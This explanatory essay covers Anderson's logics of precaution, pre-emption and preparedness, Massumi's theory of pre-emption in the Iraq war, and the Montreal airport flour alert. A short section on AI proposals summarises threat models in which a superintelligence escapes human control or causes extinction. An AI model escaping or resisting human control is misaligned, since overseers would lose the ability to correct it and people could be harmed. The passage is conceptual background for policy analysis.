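# Precaution, pre-emption and preparedness as logics of anticipatory action

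## Anderson's three logics and how to tell them apart

Anticipatory action is action that people take now because of a future event that may never happen. Western states have culled birds abroad for fear of a flu that might spread among people, traded carbon credits because of the climate decades from now, and gone to war over attacks that nobody had launched. In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson sorted such action into three "logics". Precaution means constraining or halting a process once someone has identified a threat, even an uncertain one, and before the harm becomes irreversible. Pre-emption means intervening in the conditions from which a threat might form, before it has a definite shape. Preparedness means building capacities that limit the damage after an event has begun, without trying to stop the event.

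All three logics justify action by a future event, such as an epidemic or an attack, rather than by something that has already happened. If the policy works, the event never happens. This makes it hard to tell whether the policy was needed, because a cull that prevented a pandemic and a cull that was unnecessary both leave dead birds and no pandemic. Anderson asks how an absent event can become present enough for people to act on it. His answer has three parts, which he calls styles, practices and logics.

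Anderson's cases come from the liberal democracies of North America and western Europe, and mostly concern terrorism, diseases that jump between species, and climate change. He thinks officials treat these threats alike. Each could permanently change the conditions of life, and each has a source that is hard to pick out from its surroundings, as a terrorist is in a crowd. In each, the disaster also seems to be incubating already, inside ordinary travel, farming and trade. Foiling one plot or containing one outbreak leaves the conditions that produced it in place, so the danger continues and anticipatory action becomes a permanent part of government.

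### Styles and practices

Anderson uses "style" to mean a set of statements about what the future in general is like. One old style relies on the foresight of a person of good judgement, who guards against bad fortune. Another relies on statistics, projecting forward the rate at which something has happened in the past. Anderson sees a newer style emerging alongside them and calls it "premediation", a term from the media scholar Richard Grusin. People who speak in this style describe the future as a surprise. They say it will go beyond what anyone now knows, and that part of it would stay unknowable however much anyone learned.

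A planner who believes the future is open has to lay out many possible futures, including improbable ones, rather than rely on one forecast. The list is never complete, because history is a poor guide to something new and somebody can always think of another way for things to go wrong. Anderson notes a circularity in how styles work. Officials who believe the future is open look for further possibilities, and the ones they find seem to confirm that belief.

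Practices make these general statements specific, turning "a surprise" into a particular pandemic or flood. Anderson describes three such practices: calculation, imagination and performance.

Anderson's example of calculation is the catastrophe model, which insurers and policymakers use for rare and very costly events. Risk Management Solutions, a modelling firm, built one for infectious disease. It generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when the outbreak starts, how long it lasts and what countermeasures people take. The modellers base these scenarios on virology, epidemiology and records of real epidemics. They then estimate the loss in each scenario and plot a curve showing the yearly chance that losses will exceed any given sum. This procedure puts different harms, such as lost working days and lost lives, on a single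 scale. It also lets the modellers rank causes, for instance by showing which trait of a virus speeds its spread most.

Imagination produces stories and pictures rather than the numbers that calculation produces. The British government's Foresight directorate wrote four scenarios about the country's infrastructure after climate change, titled "perpetual motion", "urban colonies", "tribal trading" and "good intentions". "Tribal trading" opens after a run of extreme weather, in a world of empty cities and clustered rural communities. Each scenario came with an artist's impression, an invented history from 2005 to 2055, and short stories about people living in that world. The directorate warned readers not to treat any of them as a prediction. It spent a year presenting them at workshops with retail and logistics businesses as aids to thinking.

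In performance, people act out the future. Anderson's example is Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, held on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own account, former senator Sam Nunn played the president, Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself, and working journalists questioned the "president" at a mock press conference. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), the scenario assumed that terrorists infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities, each victim infected ten more, about a fifth of Americans still had some immunity, and the government had 12 million doses of vaccine. By the thirteenth day of the scenario, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and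 the vaccine had run out.

In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff looked at how the designers chose the exercise's infection rate. They analysed thirty-four European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and modelled theirs on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They picked its rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because they thought it the most likely. Under the rules, no decision available to the players would have averted the disaster. The collapse was thus a premise of the exercise and is not evidence of how a real outbreak would go. The vaccine shortage, however, was real. Manufacturers had dismantled their smallpox vaccine plants after 1980, and anyone could check that the country's stockpile was small in 2001.

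Anderson thinks performance works by giving the players an experience, so that the stress and shock of the people in the room become a kind of evidence. Nunn told a congressional hearing a month later that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". The organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, and a committee chairman who watched the video of the exercise said it had made him anxious. Federal money for biodefence rose quickly in the following years, though Dark Winter cannot be the only cause, because the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came within four months of it. In *Security and the Future*, a companion paper about a RAND exercise on a nuclear explosion in California, Anderson (2010) argued that exercises make people insecure as well as secure, since the danger they stage then drives further security measures.

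### The three logics

Anderson defines a logic as a coherent way to justify, guide and carry out action on an anticipated future. He avoids the more common terms "doctrine" and "principle" because they suggest a finished set of instructions that officials merely apply. A logic can move from counter-terrorism to public health, and it changes as people use it in each field. His table compares precaution, pre-emption and preparedness on four points.

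| | Precaution | Pre-emption | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of intervention | After someone has identified the threat, before the damage becomes irreversible | Before a determinate threat has formed and before anyone has identified one | While the effects of an event are spreading |
| Kind of uncertainty | A possible future with a name | A potential future of low probability and high impact | A generic future that planners treat "as if" it were real |
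| Mode of action | Decisions, from outside a process, to constrain or halt it in time | Creation of life by immersion in the conditions from which a threat forms | Development of capabilities and resilience for a response after the event |
| Example policies | Moratoriums on new technologies, climate change mitigation, new counter-terrorism laws | Pre-emptive war, geo-engineering, the creation of new viruses for disease control | Resilience, emergency planning, protection of critical infrastructure |

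In the table, a determinate threat is one whose source and form people can name, even if nobody knows its probability. Anderson uses "creation of life" to cover new situations, markets and ways of living as well as new organisms.

Precaution is the best known of the three because governments have written it into law as the precautionary principle. It acts on an existing or possible process that might end in catastrophe if left alone. Anderson's example is carbon offsets. An emitter, usually in a rich country, exceeds their share and pays for a cut in emissions elsewhere, usually in a poor country, and the cut becomes a tradable credit. *Accumulation by Decarbonization and the Governance of Carbon Offsets* (Bumpus and Liverman 2008), Anderson's main source here, compares the official scheme under the Kyoto Protocol with the unregulated voluntary market and describes offsets as a strategy for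 accumulating capital. Anderson counts offsets as precautionary because of their timing and justification. Governments adopted them after identifying warming as a threat but before it passed a point of no return, arguing that action was justified without full proof of the harm because delay could cost far more. He adds that offsets protect an economy of continual growth.

The example fits less well on mode of action. An offset lets the buyer keep emitting, and it halts emissions only indirectly, through a new commodity. If making something new were enough for pre-emption, offsets would partly count as pre-emption too.

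Pre-emption and precaution both involve acting without certainty, out of shared apprehension about threats that emerge from an interconnected world. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Massumi, Anderson distinguishes them by whether there is a determinate threat to halt. Precaution acts from outside on a threat that has already been identified, whereas those who pre-empt have no such threat yet, so they intervene in the conditions from which one might come and set off events of their own. For example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, a year after a US security strategy had called for action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The war created new threats and lucrative markets for private security firms, and Anderson treats such results as part of how pre-emption works rather than as mistakes in carrying it out.

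The virus example in the table has the same structure. Cooper (2006), in *Preempting Emergence*, described a "biological turn" in American defence policy, in which the enemy was the microbial threat in general, wherever it might emerge. A laboratory that makes a dangerous strain to study defences against it acts before nature or an attacker can produce that strain, but it also brings the strain into existence.

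Anderson lists geo-engineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate to offset warming, under pre-emption because it starts a new process instead of stopping an old one. But he concedes that it comes after the threat has emerged, so on timing it belongs with precaution. The same policy can therefore fall under different logics depending on which row of his table is used to classify it.

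Preparedness, unlike precaution and pre-emption, does not target the event itself. Anderson's case is Britain after the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which followed the Y2K computer scare, a fuel crisis and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. The Act requires the bodies it lists to "assess the risk of an emergency occurring" from time to time, and to plan. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), police, fire and ambulance services are among the "Category 1" responders, which carry the full set of duties, while utilities and transport operators are in "Category 2" and have to co-operate and share information. In England and Wales they meet in local resilience forums, which keep a register of the risks in their area and write joint plans. The government is reviewing the Act and was still collecting opinions on it in October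 2026.

The Act's definition of an emergency shows what Anderson means by a generic future. Apart from war and terrorism, it lists kinds of damage rather than causes: loss of life, homelessness, interrupted supplies of money, food, water or fuel, and failures of communications or transport. A flood and a cyberattack that knock out the same power station are the same emergency for most practical purposes. American planners call this approach "all-hazards planning". Lakoff, writing for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina, traced it to the founding of the Federal Emergency Management Agency under President Carter, when officials merged civil defence against nuclear attack with relief for floods and earthquakes. The needs were much the same in each case: early warning, co-ordination between agencies, clear public information and quick recovery.

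It helps to distinguish an event from the disaster it may become. *Governing Events and Life* (2012), a study of British civil contingencies, places the work of responders in the interval between the two, for example when a river has burst its banks but the hospital still has power. For that interval, British authorities have built rest centres and emergency medical centres that take in anyone regardless of legal status, as well as anonymous industrial units containing back-up communication systems for firms. The British system also goes beyond preparedness, since Anderson describes it as detecting and preventing emergencies as well as handling them.

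### Four questions for sorting a policy

Different rows of the table can point to different logics, so it is safer to ask about them one at a time. Four questions are enough, the last of which comes from Anderson's discussion of costs rather than from the table.

1. When does the action come? If it comes before anyone can identify a threat, the answer points to pre-emption; between identification and irreversible harm, to precaution; once the event has begun, to preparedness. What counts is when a measure does its work, not when somebody pays for it. A council may plan a rest centre years ahead, but the centre is of no use until the flood arrives.

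2. Is the threat named? Precaution needs a named danger, such as warming from greenhouse gases. Pre-emption works on a potential that has not settled into any one form. Preparedness can do without a name altogether, because the same generators and ambulances serve for many different events.

3. Does the action constrain a process from outside, or create something new? A moratorium constrains. A pre-emptive war creates a new situation, and so does a laboratory virus. Preparedness creates things too, but it puts them among the people and systems that might suffer, whereas pre-emption works on the ground from which the threat might grow.

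4. How does the action treat its own costs and side effects? Under precaution they count against it, and its defenders have to show that the response is in proportion to the threat. Under pre-emption, Anderson argues, doing nothing is not an option, so side effects are unavoidable, and some turn into opportunities that somebody can seize. He gives no rule for preparedness. Lakoff supplies part of one in the essay on Katrina: the question "are we prepared?" directs attention to evacuation plans and hospital capacity, and away from the poverty and lack of health insurance that helped turn a hurricane into a catastrophe.

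Geo-engineering counts as precaution on the first two questions and as pre-emption on the third. The answer to the fourth would depend on whether its promoters would stop if the side effects turned out badly. A split result like this is more useful than a single label because it shows where people will disagree about a policy.

The second question is the hardest to apply, because a government can nearly always name its threat, and names vary in how specific they are. "A pandemic" is vaguer than "bird flu", which is vaguer than a particular strain that passes between humans. De Goede and Randalls (2009), in *Precaution, Preemption*, studied terrorism and climate change together and concluded that precaution and pre-emption have a joint history and "are not easily separable". They also thought that catastrophic visions on both subjects tend to shut down debate. The first conclusion counts against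 any reading of Anderson in which every policy has exactly one logic, but counts less against the four questions, which allow for a mixture.

### Risk management from past frequencies

All three logics differ from ordinary risk management, which relies on a long record of similar events and assumes that next year will resemble that record. For example, an insurer that has followed a million drivers for ten years knows roughly what fraction of them will crash next year and what a crash costs. Multiplying the yearly crash frequency by the average cost gives the premium that would just cover the claims.

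Precaution applies where people can name the harm but have no record of similar cases from which to estimate its frequency. Climate change is an example, because there is only one Earth to observe. Defenders of precaution ask for action anyway, and they rely partly on keeping the response in proportion to the threatened harm, where an insurer would multiply probability by loss. Pre-emption is even further from the insurer's method, because until a threat takes form there is no class of events to count.

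Lakoff (2007) argues in *Preparing for the Next Emergency* that preparedness takes over where a threat reaches the limits of insurance and nobody can calculate its probability. Planners then choose which threats to prepare for on other grounds. The US Department of Homeland Security picked fifteen disaster scenarios for its national plan because they were plausible and catastrophic in scale. Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who had led the eradication of smallpox, similarly said that a smallpox attack was unlikely but would be "a real catastrophe".

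Catastrophe models make this line less clear than it sounds. They produce yearly probabilities, but largely from simulated events, which in effect stand in for a long historical record that doesn't exist. The sociologist Ulrich Beck had argued that certain modern risks are beyond calculation, and Anderson uses the models to reply that people calculate them anyway. But whether an insurer should trust the results depends on how well the simulated pandemics represent the ones that could happen.

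### Anderson's cautions

Anderson offers the scheme as a starting point for research and says that it risks making the differences between the logics too tidy. A response to a single crisis can combine several logics. For example, a government worried about flu may restrict poultry farming, fund laboratory work on new strains and stockpile hospital beds. No logic belongs to a particular actor or target.

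Besides these three logics, Anderson mentions deterrence, insurance, and the duty of foresight in contract and negligence law. Deterrence prevents an opponent's act by a credible threat of retaliation or disruption, so it needs an opponent who can weigh consequences. Lakoff points out that the Cold War exercises that Dark Winter descended from had a team playing the enemy. Dark Winter had no such team because its designers assumed an attacker nobody could deter, so the players spent their two days on the country's own weaknesses.

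Anderson's last caution is against "facile denunciation" of everything governments do about the future. He is not persuaded by the complaint that such action closes the future off, since the officials concerned assume it will stay open. He wants critics to ask whose lives a policy protects, and whose it abandons or destroys. The answers differ across his three examples. Offsets protect economic growth. The war in Iraq protected a way of life in one set of countries by wrecking lives in another. British emergency planning protects human beings in general, along with the infrastructure that keeps businesses running. The four sorting questions do not cover this issue, and two policies that follow the same logic can harm very different people.

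### Terms for the AI proposals

Proposals to act now against a disaster from artificial intelligence mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A common measure of these models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that this number has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 operations. The worry behind the proposals is that superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all important domains, could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is a critical reply to two publications of that year that predicted such an outcome,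 "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the argument it lays out, AI that improves AI sets off an intelligence explosion, which produces a superintelligence whose aims prove lethal to people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the term "loss of control" to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, and allows that some such futures would leave humanity alive but permanently marginal.

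## The Iraq war and Massumi's theory of pre-emption

The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the main example behind Brian Massumi's theory of pre-emption, which Anderson borrowed for his own scheme. President George W. Bush had given the reasoning for such a war nine months earlier, in a speech to graduating cadets at West Point that did not mention Iraq. In *Graduation Speech at West Point*, Bush (2002) argued that Cold War doctrines no longer covered every enemy. He said deterrence meant nothing to terrorist networks with no country or citizens to defend, and containment would fail once a dictator could put weapons of mass destruction on a missile or slip them to terrorists. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize," he said, "we will have waited too long." According to the Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech*, a senior aide summed up the speech in one word, "preemption",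 which Bush had not used before.

The administration made this official policy in September 2002, in a new National Security Strategy. In his signed introduction, Bush promised to act against threats "before they are fully formed". *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, gives the fuller argument. It contends that the Soviet Union was cautious and regarded such weapons as a last resort, while the leaders of "rogue states" would gamble with their people's lives. These leaders wanted the weapons to make up for weak conventional forces and to blackmail the United States into leaving them alone, and terrorists sought martyrdom. Both could hide the weapons and use them without warning, so a government that waited for signs of an attack might see none before it happened. The chapter concludes that the greater the possible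 harm, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy would strike.

Pre-emption was only part of this plan. The same chapter covers missile defence, export controls and "consequence management", the response after an attack, which Anderson would call preparedness. The administration also said that it would not use force in every case, that it would weigh the consequences, and that its purpose would always be to remove "a specific threat". Massumi, by contrast, reads the doctrine as aiming at threats that have no specific form.

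### "Pre-emptive" and "preventive" war

Lawyers and strategists use "pre-emption" for striking first against an imminent attack, and "preventive war" for war against a more distant threat. The usual legal test comes from the burning of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York State in 1837 to burn the ship. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An army massing at the border might meet that test, but a weapons programme that could produce a bomb in five years does not.

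The White House acknowledged this rule in 2002. Jurists had usually required an imminent threat, it noted, most often a visible mobilisation of forces, and it proposed to "adapt" the idea of imminence to enemies who don't mobilise visibly. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* explains, all American presidents had reserved a right to pre-empt an imminent attack, and Bush added a right to disarm a state that might threaten the country at some later time. In the lawyers' vocabulary, then, Iraq was a preventive war, because nobody had shown that an Iraqi attack was about to begin. (The American and British governments rested their formal legal case mainly on earlier resolutions of the UN Security Council.)

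Massumi uses "pre-emption" and "prevention" differently from lawyers. In law, whether a war is pre-emptive depends on how soon the attack would come, whereas for Massumi it depends on how definite the threat is. Cooper draws the same contrast in describing the threat in the 2002 strategy as "not so much imminent as emergent". Massumi uses "prevention" to mean dealing with the known causes of a known danger. The invasion of Iraq was therefore preventive in the legal sense, but for Massumi it was pre-emptive and the opposite of prevention.

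Whether the Iraqi threat was indefinite is open to dispute. Officials named a country, a ruler and a class of weapons. In a news report about the strategy, carried by U.S. Northern Command, they said that Iraq was actively pursuing nuclear weapons and already had missiles to deliver them. People could check these claims, and after the invasion an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles. This looks like a determinate threat that the government was wrong about.

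But before the attack that officials feared could happen, Iraq would have to build or keep the weapons and decide to use them or give them away, and terrorists would then have to choose a target and reach it. None of this had happened, and an inspector who found an empty warehouse could not show that it never would. Only the weapons were a determinate threat, so the answer depends on whether the war was meant to counter the weapons or the attack.

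### What each logic assumes

Massumi, a professor of communication at the University of Montreal, developed the theory in articles from 2005 onwards and collected several of them in *Ontopower* (Duke University Press, 2015). *Prevention, Deterrence, Preemption* (Massumi, 2017) presents the three as different strategies for neutralising a threat. They differ in what people must be able to know before using them and in what triggers them.

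Prevention needs the most knowledge, because it assumes that investigators can measure a threat and find its causes. Gross (2021), in *Ontopouvoir*, takes an example from the French edition of the book. A government treats social conflict as an effect of poverty, which it can measure with economic and health statistics, so it reduces poverty and expects less conflict. The cause already exists, and the policy works on it directly. UN weapons inspectors did something similar in Iraq in the 1990s when they counted missiles and took apart factories.

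Deterrence takes over when it is too late to deal with the causes of a threat. It still assumes a good deal of knowledge, because each side knows who its enemy is and roughly what the enemy's missiles can do. But the cause of action is now a future event, since each side builds missiles because of a nuclear attack that has not happened. The missiles put both sides in permanent danger, and fear of that danger keeps each from attacking. Massumi points out that this balance needs opponents of similar strength who share a minimum of common sense and some concern for human survival.

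Pre-emption applies when a threat's causes cannot be identified and there is no balance of forces to deter it. The Bush administration made this argument about terrorists, who had no comparable forces and did not fear death. Massumi argues that the uncertainty is "objective", meaning that more spying would not remove it because the threat has not yet formed. After 11 September, the American media asked why "they" hated the country, and the government answered that the enemy was evil, which left no motive to study or bargain over. In *Ontopower by Brian Massumi*, a review in Society and Space, Philipp Kender infers that a pre-emptive action has no object when it starts.

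Massumi thinks pre-emption produces what it fights. "Preemption does not prevent, it effects," he wrote in his 2005 essay *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact*. Nobody can build a defence against a threat with no form, so the government goes on the offensive and provokes the threat into taking one. It then has a real enemy in a known place, which soldiers can fight. But the government also comes to resemble that enemy, because it too must be able to strike anywhere without warning.

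At West Point Bush had claimed the opposite, saying that in confronting lawless regimes "we do not create a problem, we reveal a problem". If Bush was right, the invaders of Iraq should have found enemies who were already there and dangerous, whereas if Massumi was right, most of the enemies they fought should have become enemies because of the invasion.

Massumi's history of these logics is less consistent than his definitions of them. The 2005 essay associates the Cold War with prevention, while *Ontopower* associates it with deterrence. The change matters little for Iraq, but it makes the claim that each political era has its own logic seem rather imprecise.

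### Operative logics

Massumi calls pre-emption an "operative logic", a way of knowing and acting that keeps reproducing the conditions for its own use. In his definition, which Mateus (2017) quotes in *Brian Massumi, Ontopower*, such a logic joins an ontology (an account of what exists) to an epistemology (an account of what people can know) and thereby gains "powers of self-causation". The ontology of pre-emption is that threats exist as potentials before they take any form, and its epistemology is that nobody can identify them in advance.

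Officials who believe that threats are everywhere and unidentifiable are not reassured when a search finds nothing, so they act anyway. Their action makes new enemies, many of them hard to tell from the people around them. This confirms the officials' belief that threats can come from anywhere, and they act again. Defeating one enemy does not end the cycle, because others can still emerge.

Massumi (2009), in *National Enterprise Emergency*, uses the Iraqi insurgency's roadside bombs as a model of this kind of threat because they blend into their surroundings until they explode. He argues that the same view of danger then spread to the weather. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Bush promised New Orleans help from National Guard units back from Iraq and an airborne division back from Afghanistan. When drought brought fires to Greece in 2007, counter-terrorism agencies investigated because nobody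 could rule out arson, and a minister called the fires an "asymmetric threat". Massumi comments that "a negative can never be proven", so a lack of evidence does not limit where the military might have to act.

Deterrence is an operative logic too, since one side's missiles give the other a reason to build more. But deterrence can settle into a balance, and while it works, neither side launches its missiles. Pre-emption cannot settle in this way. Massumi calls the power it gives a state "ontopower", meaning power over what comes into existence, whereas older forms of power managed people who already existed. Kender adds that the state's main aim is to stop anyone else from shaping the threat first.

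Read literally, this treats the logic as an agent that acts by itself and leaves out the officials, contractors and voters. A more modest reading is that some policies create feedback, so that their failures become arguments for continuing them. Massumi's best evidence that anyone in government thought in his terms is a single remark by one Bush aide, which the journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2004. The aide mocked "the reality-based community" for studying reality while the administration was making it. In a video talk that Aphelis posted, Massumi treats the remark as a fair description of how pre-emption works.

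### Side effects in Iraq

Anderson's phrase "immersion in the conditions" resembles Cooper's statement that the doctrine requires people to become "immersed in its conditions of emergence". Anderson took from Massumi the claim that pre-emption is indifferent to its side effects, since each new danger becomes an occasion for more action or for profit.

Much of what followed the invasion fits this claim. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, putting several hundred thousand soldiers out of work, and barred senior members of the deposed Baath party from public jobs. An insurgency grew quickly. In September 2003 Bush was already calling Iraq the "central front" in the war on terror, which made a danger that the war had greatly enlarged a reason for continuing it. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant, had been in Iraq before the invasion, which gives Bush's "reveal"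 some support. But he built a large following only during the occupation, and he did not swear allegiance to Osama bin Laden until 2004. His organisation later became Islamic State, which captured the city of Mosul in 2014 and brought American forces back to fight it.

The evidence that officials were indifferent to such effects is weaker. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told another committee that this was "wildly off the mark". Wolfowitz was wrong about the side effects, but he would have had no need to dispute the estimate if he had been indifferent to them.

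Setbacks also changed the policy later. After his party lost control of Congress in November 2006, Bush replaced his defence secretary and sent more than 20,000 extra troops to reduce the violence. In 2008 he signed an agreement to leave Iraq by the end of 2011. The doctrine did not automatically extend to every state that seemed to qualify. The 2002 strategy described North Korea as the world's main supplier of ballistic missiles, yet when North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, Bush responded with sanctions and talks. North Korea's ability to do terrible damage to Seoul seems to have deterred the United States from attacking.

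Anderson's claim holds up better for the decision to invade than for the war as a whole. To see why, suppose an attack has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a war costing *C* would prevent it. Ordinary risk analysis favours the war only if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. When *L* is a destroyed city and nobody can estimate *p*, an advocate of war can always suggest a value of *p* that sounds small but is large enough to justify the war. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney went further and said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. That sets *p* at 1, so hardly any realistic value of *C* can rule out action, even when officials care about costs.

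### The war as precaution

Reasoning of this sort is familiar from environmental policy, and several scholars classify the war on terror as precaution. *Governing terrorism through risk: taking precautions, (un)knowing the future* (Aradau and Van Munster, 2007) uses Michel Foucault's work on government to study how states govern terrorism as a risk. It rejects the view of Ulrich Beck's "risk society" as a stage of modern history. A writer for E-International Relations draws on the article to argue that officials must act even without verifiable knowledge. In *Precaution against Terrorism*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener and the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern also group counter-terrorism measures with precautionary rules on health and the environment.

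One good reason to call the Iraq war precautionary is that Iraq bore the burden of proof. A strict precautionary rule requires the manufacturer to show that a chemical is safe, rather than the regulator to show that it is harmful. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and required a full account of its weapons programmes. The United States treated gaps in that account as signs of concealment, so Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons.

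Cooper takes a position between the two camps. She describes precaution and pre-emption as the passive and active forms of one response to catastrophe, and finds the 2002 doctrine closer to environmental precaution than to any earlier doctrine of war. She writes that both give "our suspicions, fears and panics" the force of law. But precaution halts a suspect technology, while pre-emption speeds up innovation to get ahead of the danger. Bush's government illustrates the difference, since it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and from a UN effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons. Even so, the editor of a foreign-policy journal suggested in 2002 that the new doctrine gave the world rules for acting early on climate change.

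These writers agree on most of the facts about Iraq but disagree about how to classify the war because they look at different features. Those who look at the justification, which was to act without proof against a catastrophic harm, call it precaution, while those who look at the action, in which an army overthrew a government and created a new political order, call it pre-emption. Anderson's table gives these features separate rows but assumes that they go together, which they did not in Iraq. His precaution also requires proportion, as does the French environmental law of 1995 that Cooper quotes, which calls for "effective and proportionate measures". The administration promised measured force, but without an estimate of *p* nobody could say what would have been proportionate.

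The choice of label also affects the remedy. Stern and Wiener accept that officials should consider worst cases, but warn that acting on worst cases alone can create new dangers. They want an analysis of the whole "portfolio" of risks, both those a measure would increase and those it would reduce. The United States already had a mechanism for reviewing precautionary health and environmental rules this way, and they urged it to create one for counter-terrorism and national security.

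Their proposal exposes a gap in the worst-case argument for the war. If the invasion might itself provoke a catastrophe, with probability *q* and loss *M*, then *p* × *L* has to exceed *C* + *q* × *M* to justify the war. Anyone who treats a small *p* as certain should treat a small *q* the same way, and worst-case thinking then counts against invading as well as for it. Reviewers could have raised this with the administration in 2002 without settling either probability. Massumi would presumably reply that such a review assumes analysts can list and compare threats, whereas pre-emption rests on the premise that they cannot. But whether the threats were beyond analysis is the point in dispute, and the administration's claim that they were does not settle it.

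### Critics of *Ontopower*

Kender makes a similar complaint in Society and Space. He suspects that Massumi took the administration at its word and inflated what was only "a convenient justification for state aggression" into a new form of power. The order of events gives this some support. PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) noted that the doctrine would support the campaign for military action against Saddam Hussein. Massumi himself cites evidence that Bush had decided on war by the summer of 2002, and perhaps as early as November 2001, before the strategy came out. He takes this as typical of pre-emption, in which decisions are foregone conclusions made without deliberation. But the record would look much the same if Bush had wanted the war for other reasons and needed a doctrine to defend it.

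Kender also objects that Massumi claims to continue Foucault's work while changing what Foucault meant by power. For Foucault, power is a relation between people. In *Ontopower*, only the state's security apparatus and capitalism exercise it, so resistance becomes a contest of strength in which one ruling force replaces another.

Other reviewers found the central concept, ontopower, hard to define. Mateus thought that pre-emption connects the chapters but that Massumi never fully explains ontopower, including how it relates to Foucault's "biopower", the management of the life of populations. Chaput (2017), in *Brian Massumi, Ontopower*, noticed that ontopower seems to begin with the attacks of 11 September in this book, but with the economic thought of the Scottish Enlightenment in another that Massumi published the same year. She regards such shifts as deliberate, part of a style meant to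 make the reader feel the argument. Her more serious objection concerns agency. Massumi avoids the word and writes of "triggering" and "priming" instead, which leaves a reader who dislikes pre-emption unsure what anyone could do about it. This is a weakness in a theory of the Iraq war, because identifiable people made the decisions and some later changed course.

The warmest review of Massumi's *Ontopower* was Phil Reynolds's in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal. Reynolds suggested that the book might be the most important addition to grand strategy since Clausewitz's *On War*. His reading relies very little on Massumi's metaphysics. He took the book as a warning to professionals that a nation could convince itself to pre-empt a threat that doesn't exist, and so start a war.

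### After Bush

*Ontopower* left open whether pre-emption would outlast the government that announced it. In *Preemption Today*, Massumi (2025) argues that it has. Later presidents dropped the doctrine from their official security policy, although it now appears in NATO's strategy. In Massumi's account, the logic continued unannounced in American military practice and moved into domestic life, taking a somewhat different form in each setting. His examples are drone warfare against insurgents, the Chinese surveillance state's turn to "pre-crime", talk about safety in North America, conspiracy thinking in Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and machine learning.

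Extending Massumi's theory beyond Iraq changes what would count as evidence. For Iraq, Massumi could quote a president and a published strategy, and Kender could ask whether he had trusted them too much. Where no government announces a doctrine, anyone applying the theory has to show from the practice itself that people are acting on a threat with no definite form, and that their action helps to produce it. It would take a good deal of argument to show that a drone strike on a man whom an intelligence agency has identified by name meets the first condition, because the threat seems to have a definite form.

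## A false alarm at Montreal airport and threat as affective fact

Massumi's simplest example of pre-emption is a civilian one. In early May 2005, white powder turned up at the airport in Montreal, and the authorities closed it in case the powder was anthrax. People in white decontamination suits went in, and police held back the crowds. The closure affected distant airports with flights due to land in Montreal, and the news media followed it live. By the next day, the authorities knew that the powder was flour. They had acted on a threat with no definite form, and their action had caused the disruption.

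In his 2005 essay on the affective fact, Massumi is most interested in the name the incident kept. Follow-up reports called it a "toxic substance alert", and as far as he knew nobody ever called it a flour alert. He argues that the threat stayed real after the powder proved harmless. He calls a threat an "affective fact" when it counts as real because people felt it and acted on it, whether or not a danger existed. "Affect" here means bodily feeling before anyone has put it into words.

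### From powder to fact

The process starts with a sign that Massumi, borrowing from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, calls an "index". For Peirce, an index has a real connection to its object, as smoke has to fire. Fire normally comes before smoke, but at the airport the order was reversed, because the powder pointed to an attack that might be about to happen.

When officials then raise the alarm, they name the danger, which turns vague unease into a specific fear. Once people have heard "toxic", flour "no longer has the conviviality of cake", as Massumi puts it, and the powder frightens them as a poison would.

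The alarm produces fear, and the fear produces the disruption. Massumi puts this in three short sentences: "Threat triggers fear. The fear is of disruption. The fear is a disruption." People fear an anthrax attack partly because it would close the airport, strand passengers and frighten the city. Closing the airport as a precaution does all of this at once, without an attack. (The argument covers only some of what people fear, since anthrax also kills, and no alarm can do that for it.)

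In the last step the threat becomes a fact in retrospect. The competent response reassured travellers, so nobody was angry about the closure. Meanwhile the news repeated the name and the details began to fade. Massumi thinks that after enough repetitions people could easily conclude that there really had been anthrax at the airport, which would turn the affective fact into an ordinary false belief.

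This last step has the least support. Massumi cites one page of the newspaper *La Presse*, from 10 May 2005, to show that the name stuck, but he offers no evidence that anybody came to believe there had been anthrax. The name was also accurate, because people usually name an alert after the danger it concerned and understand that a bomb scare, for example, need not involve a bomb.

### What the 2010 essay added

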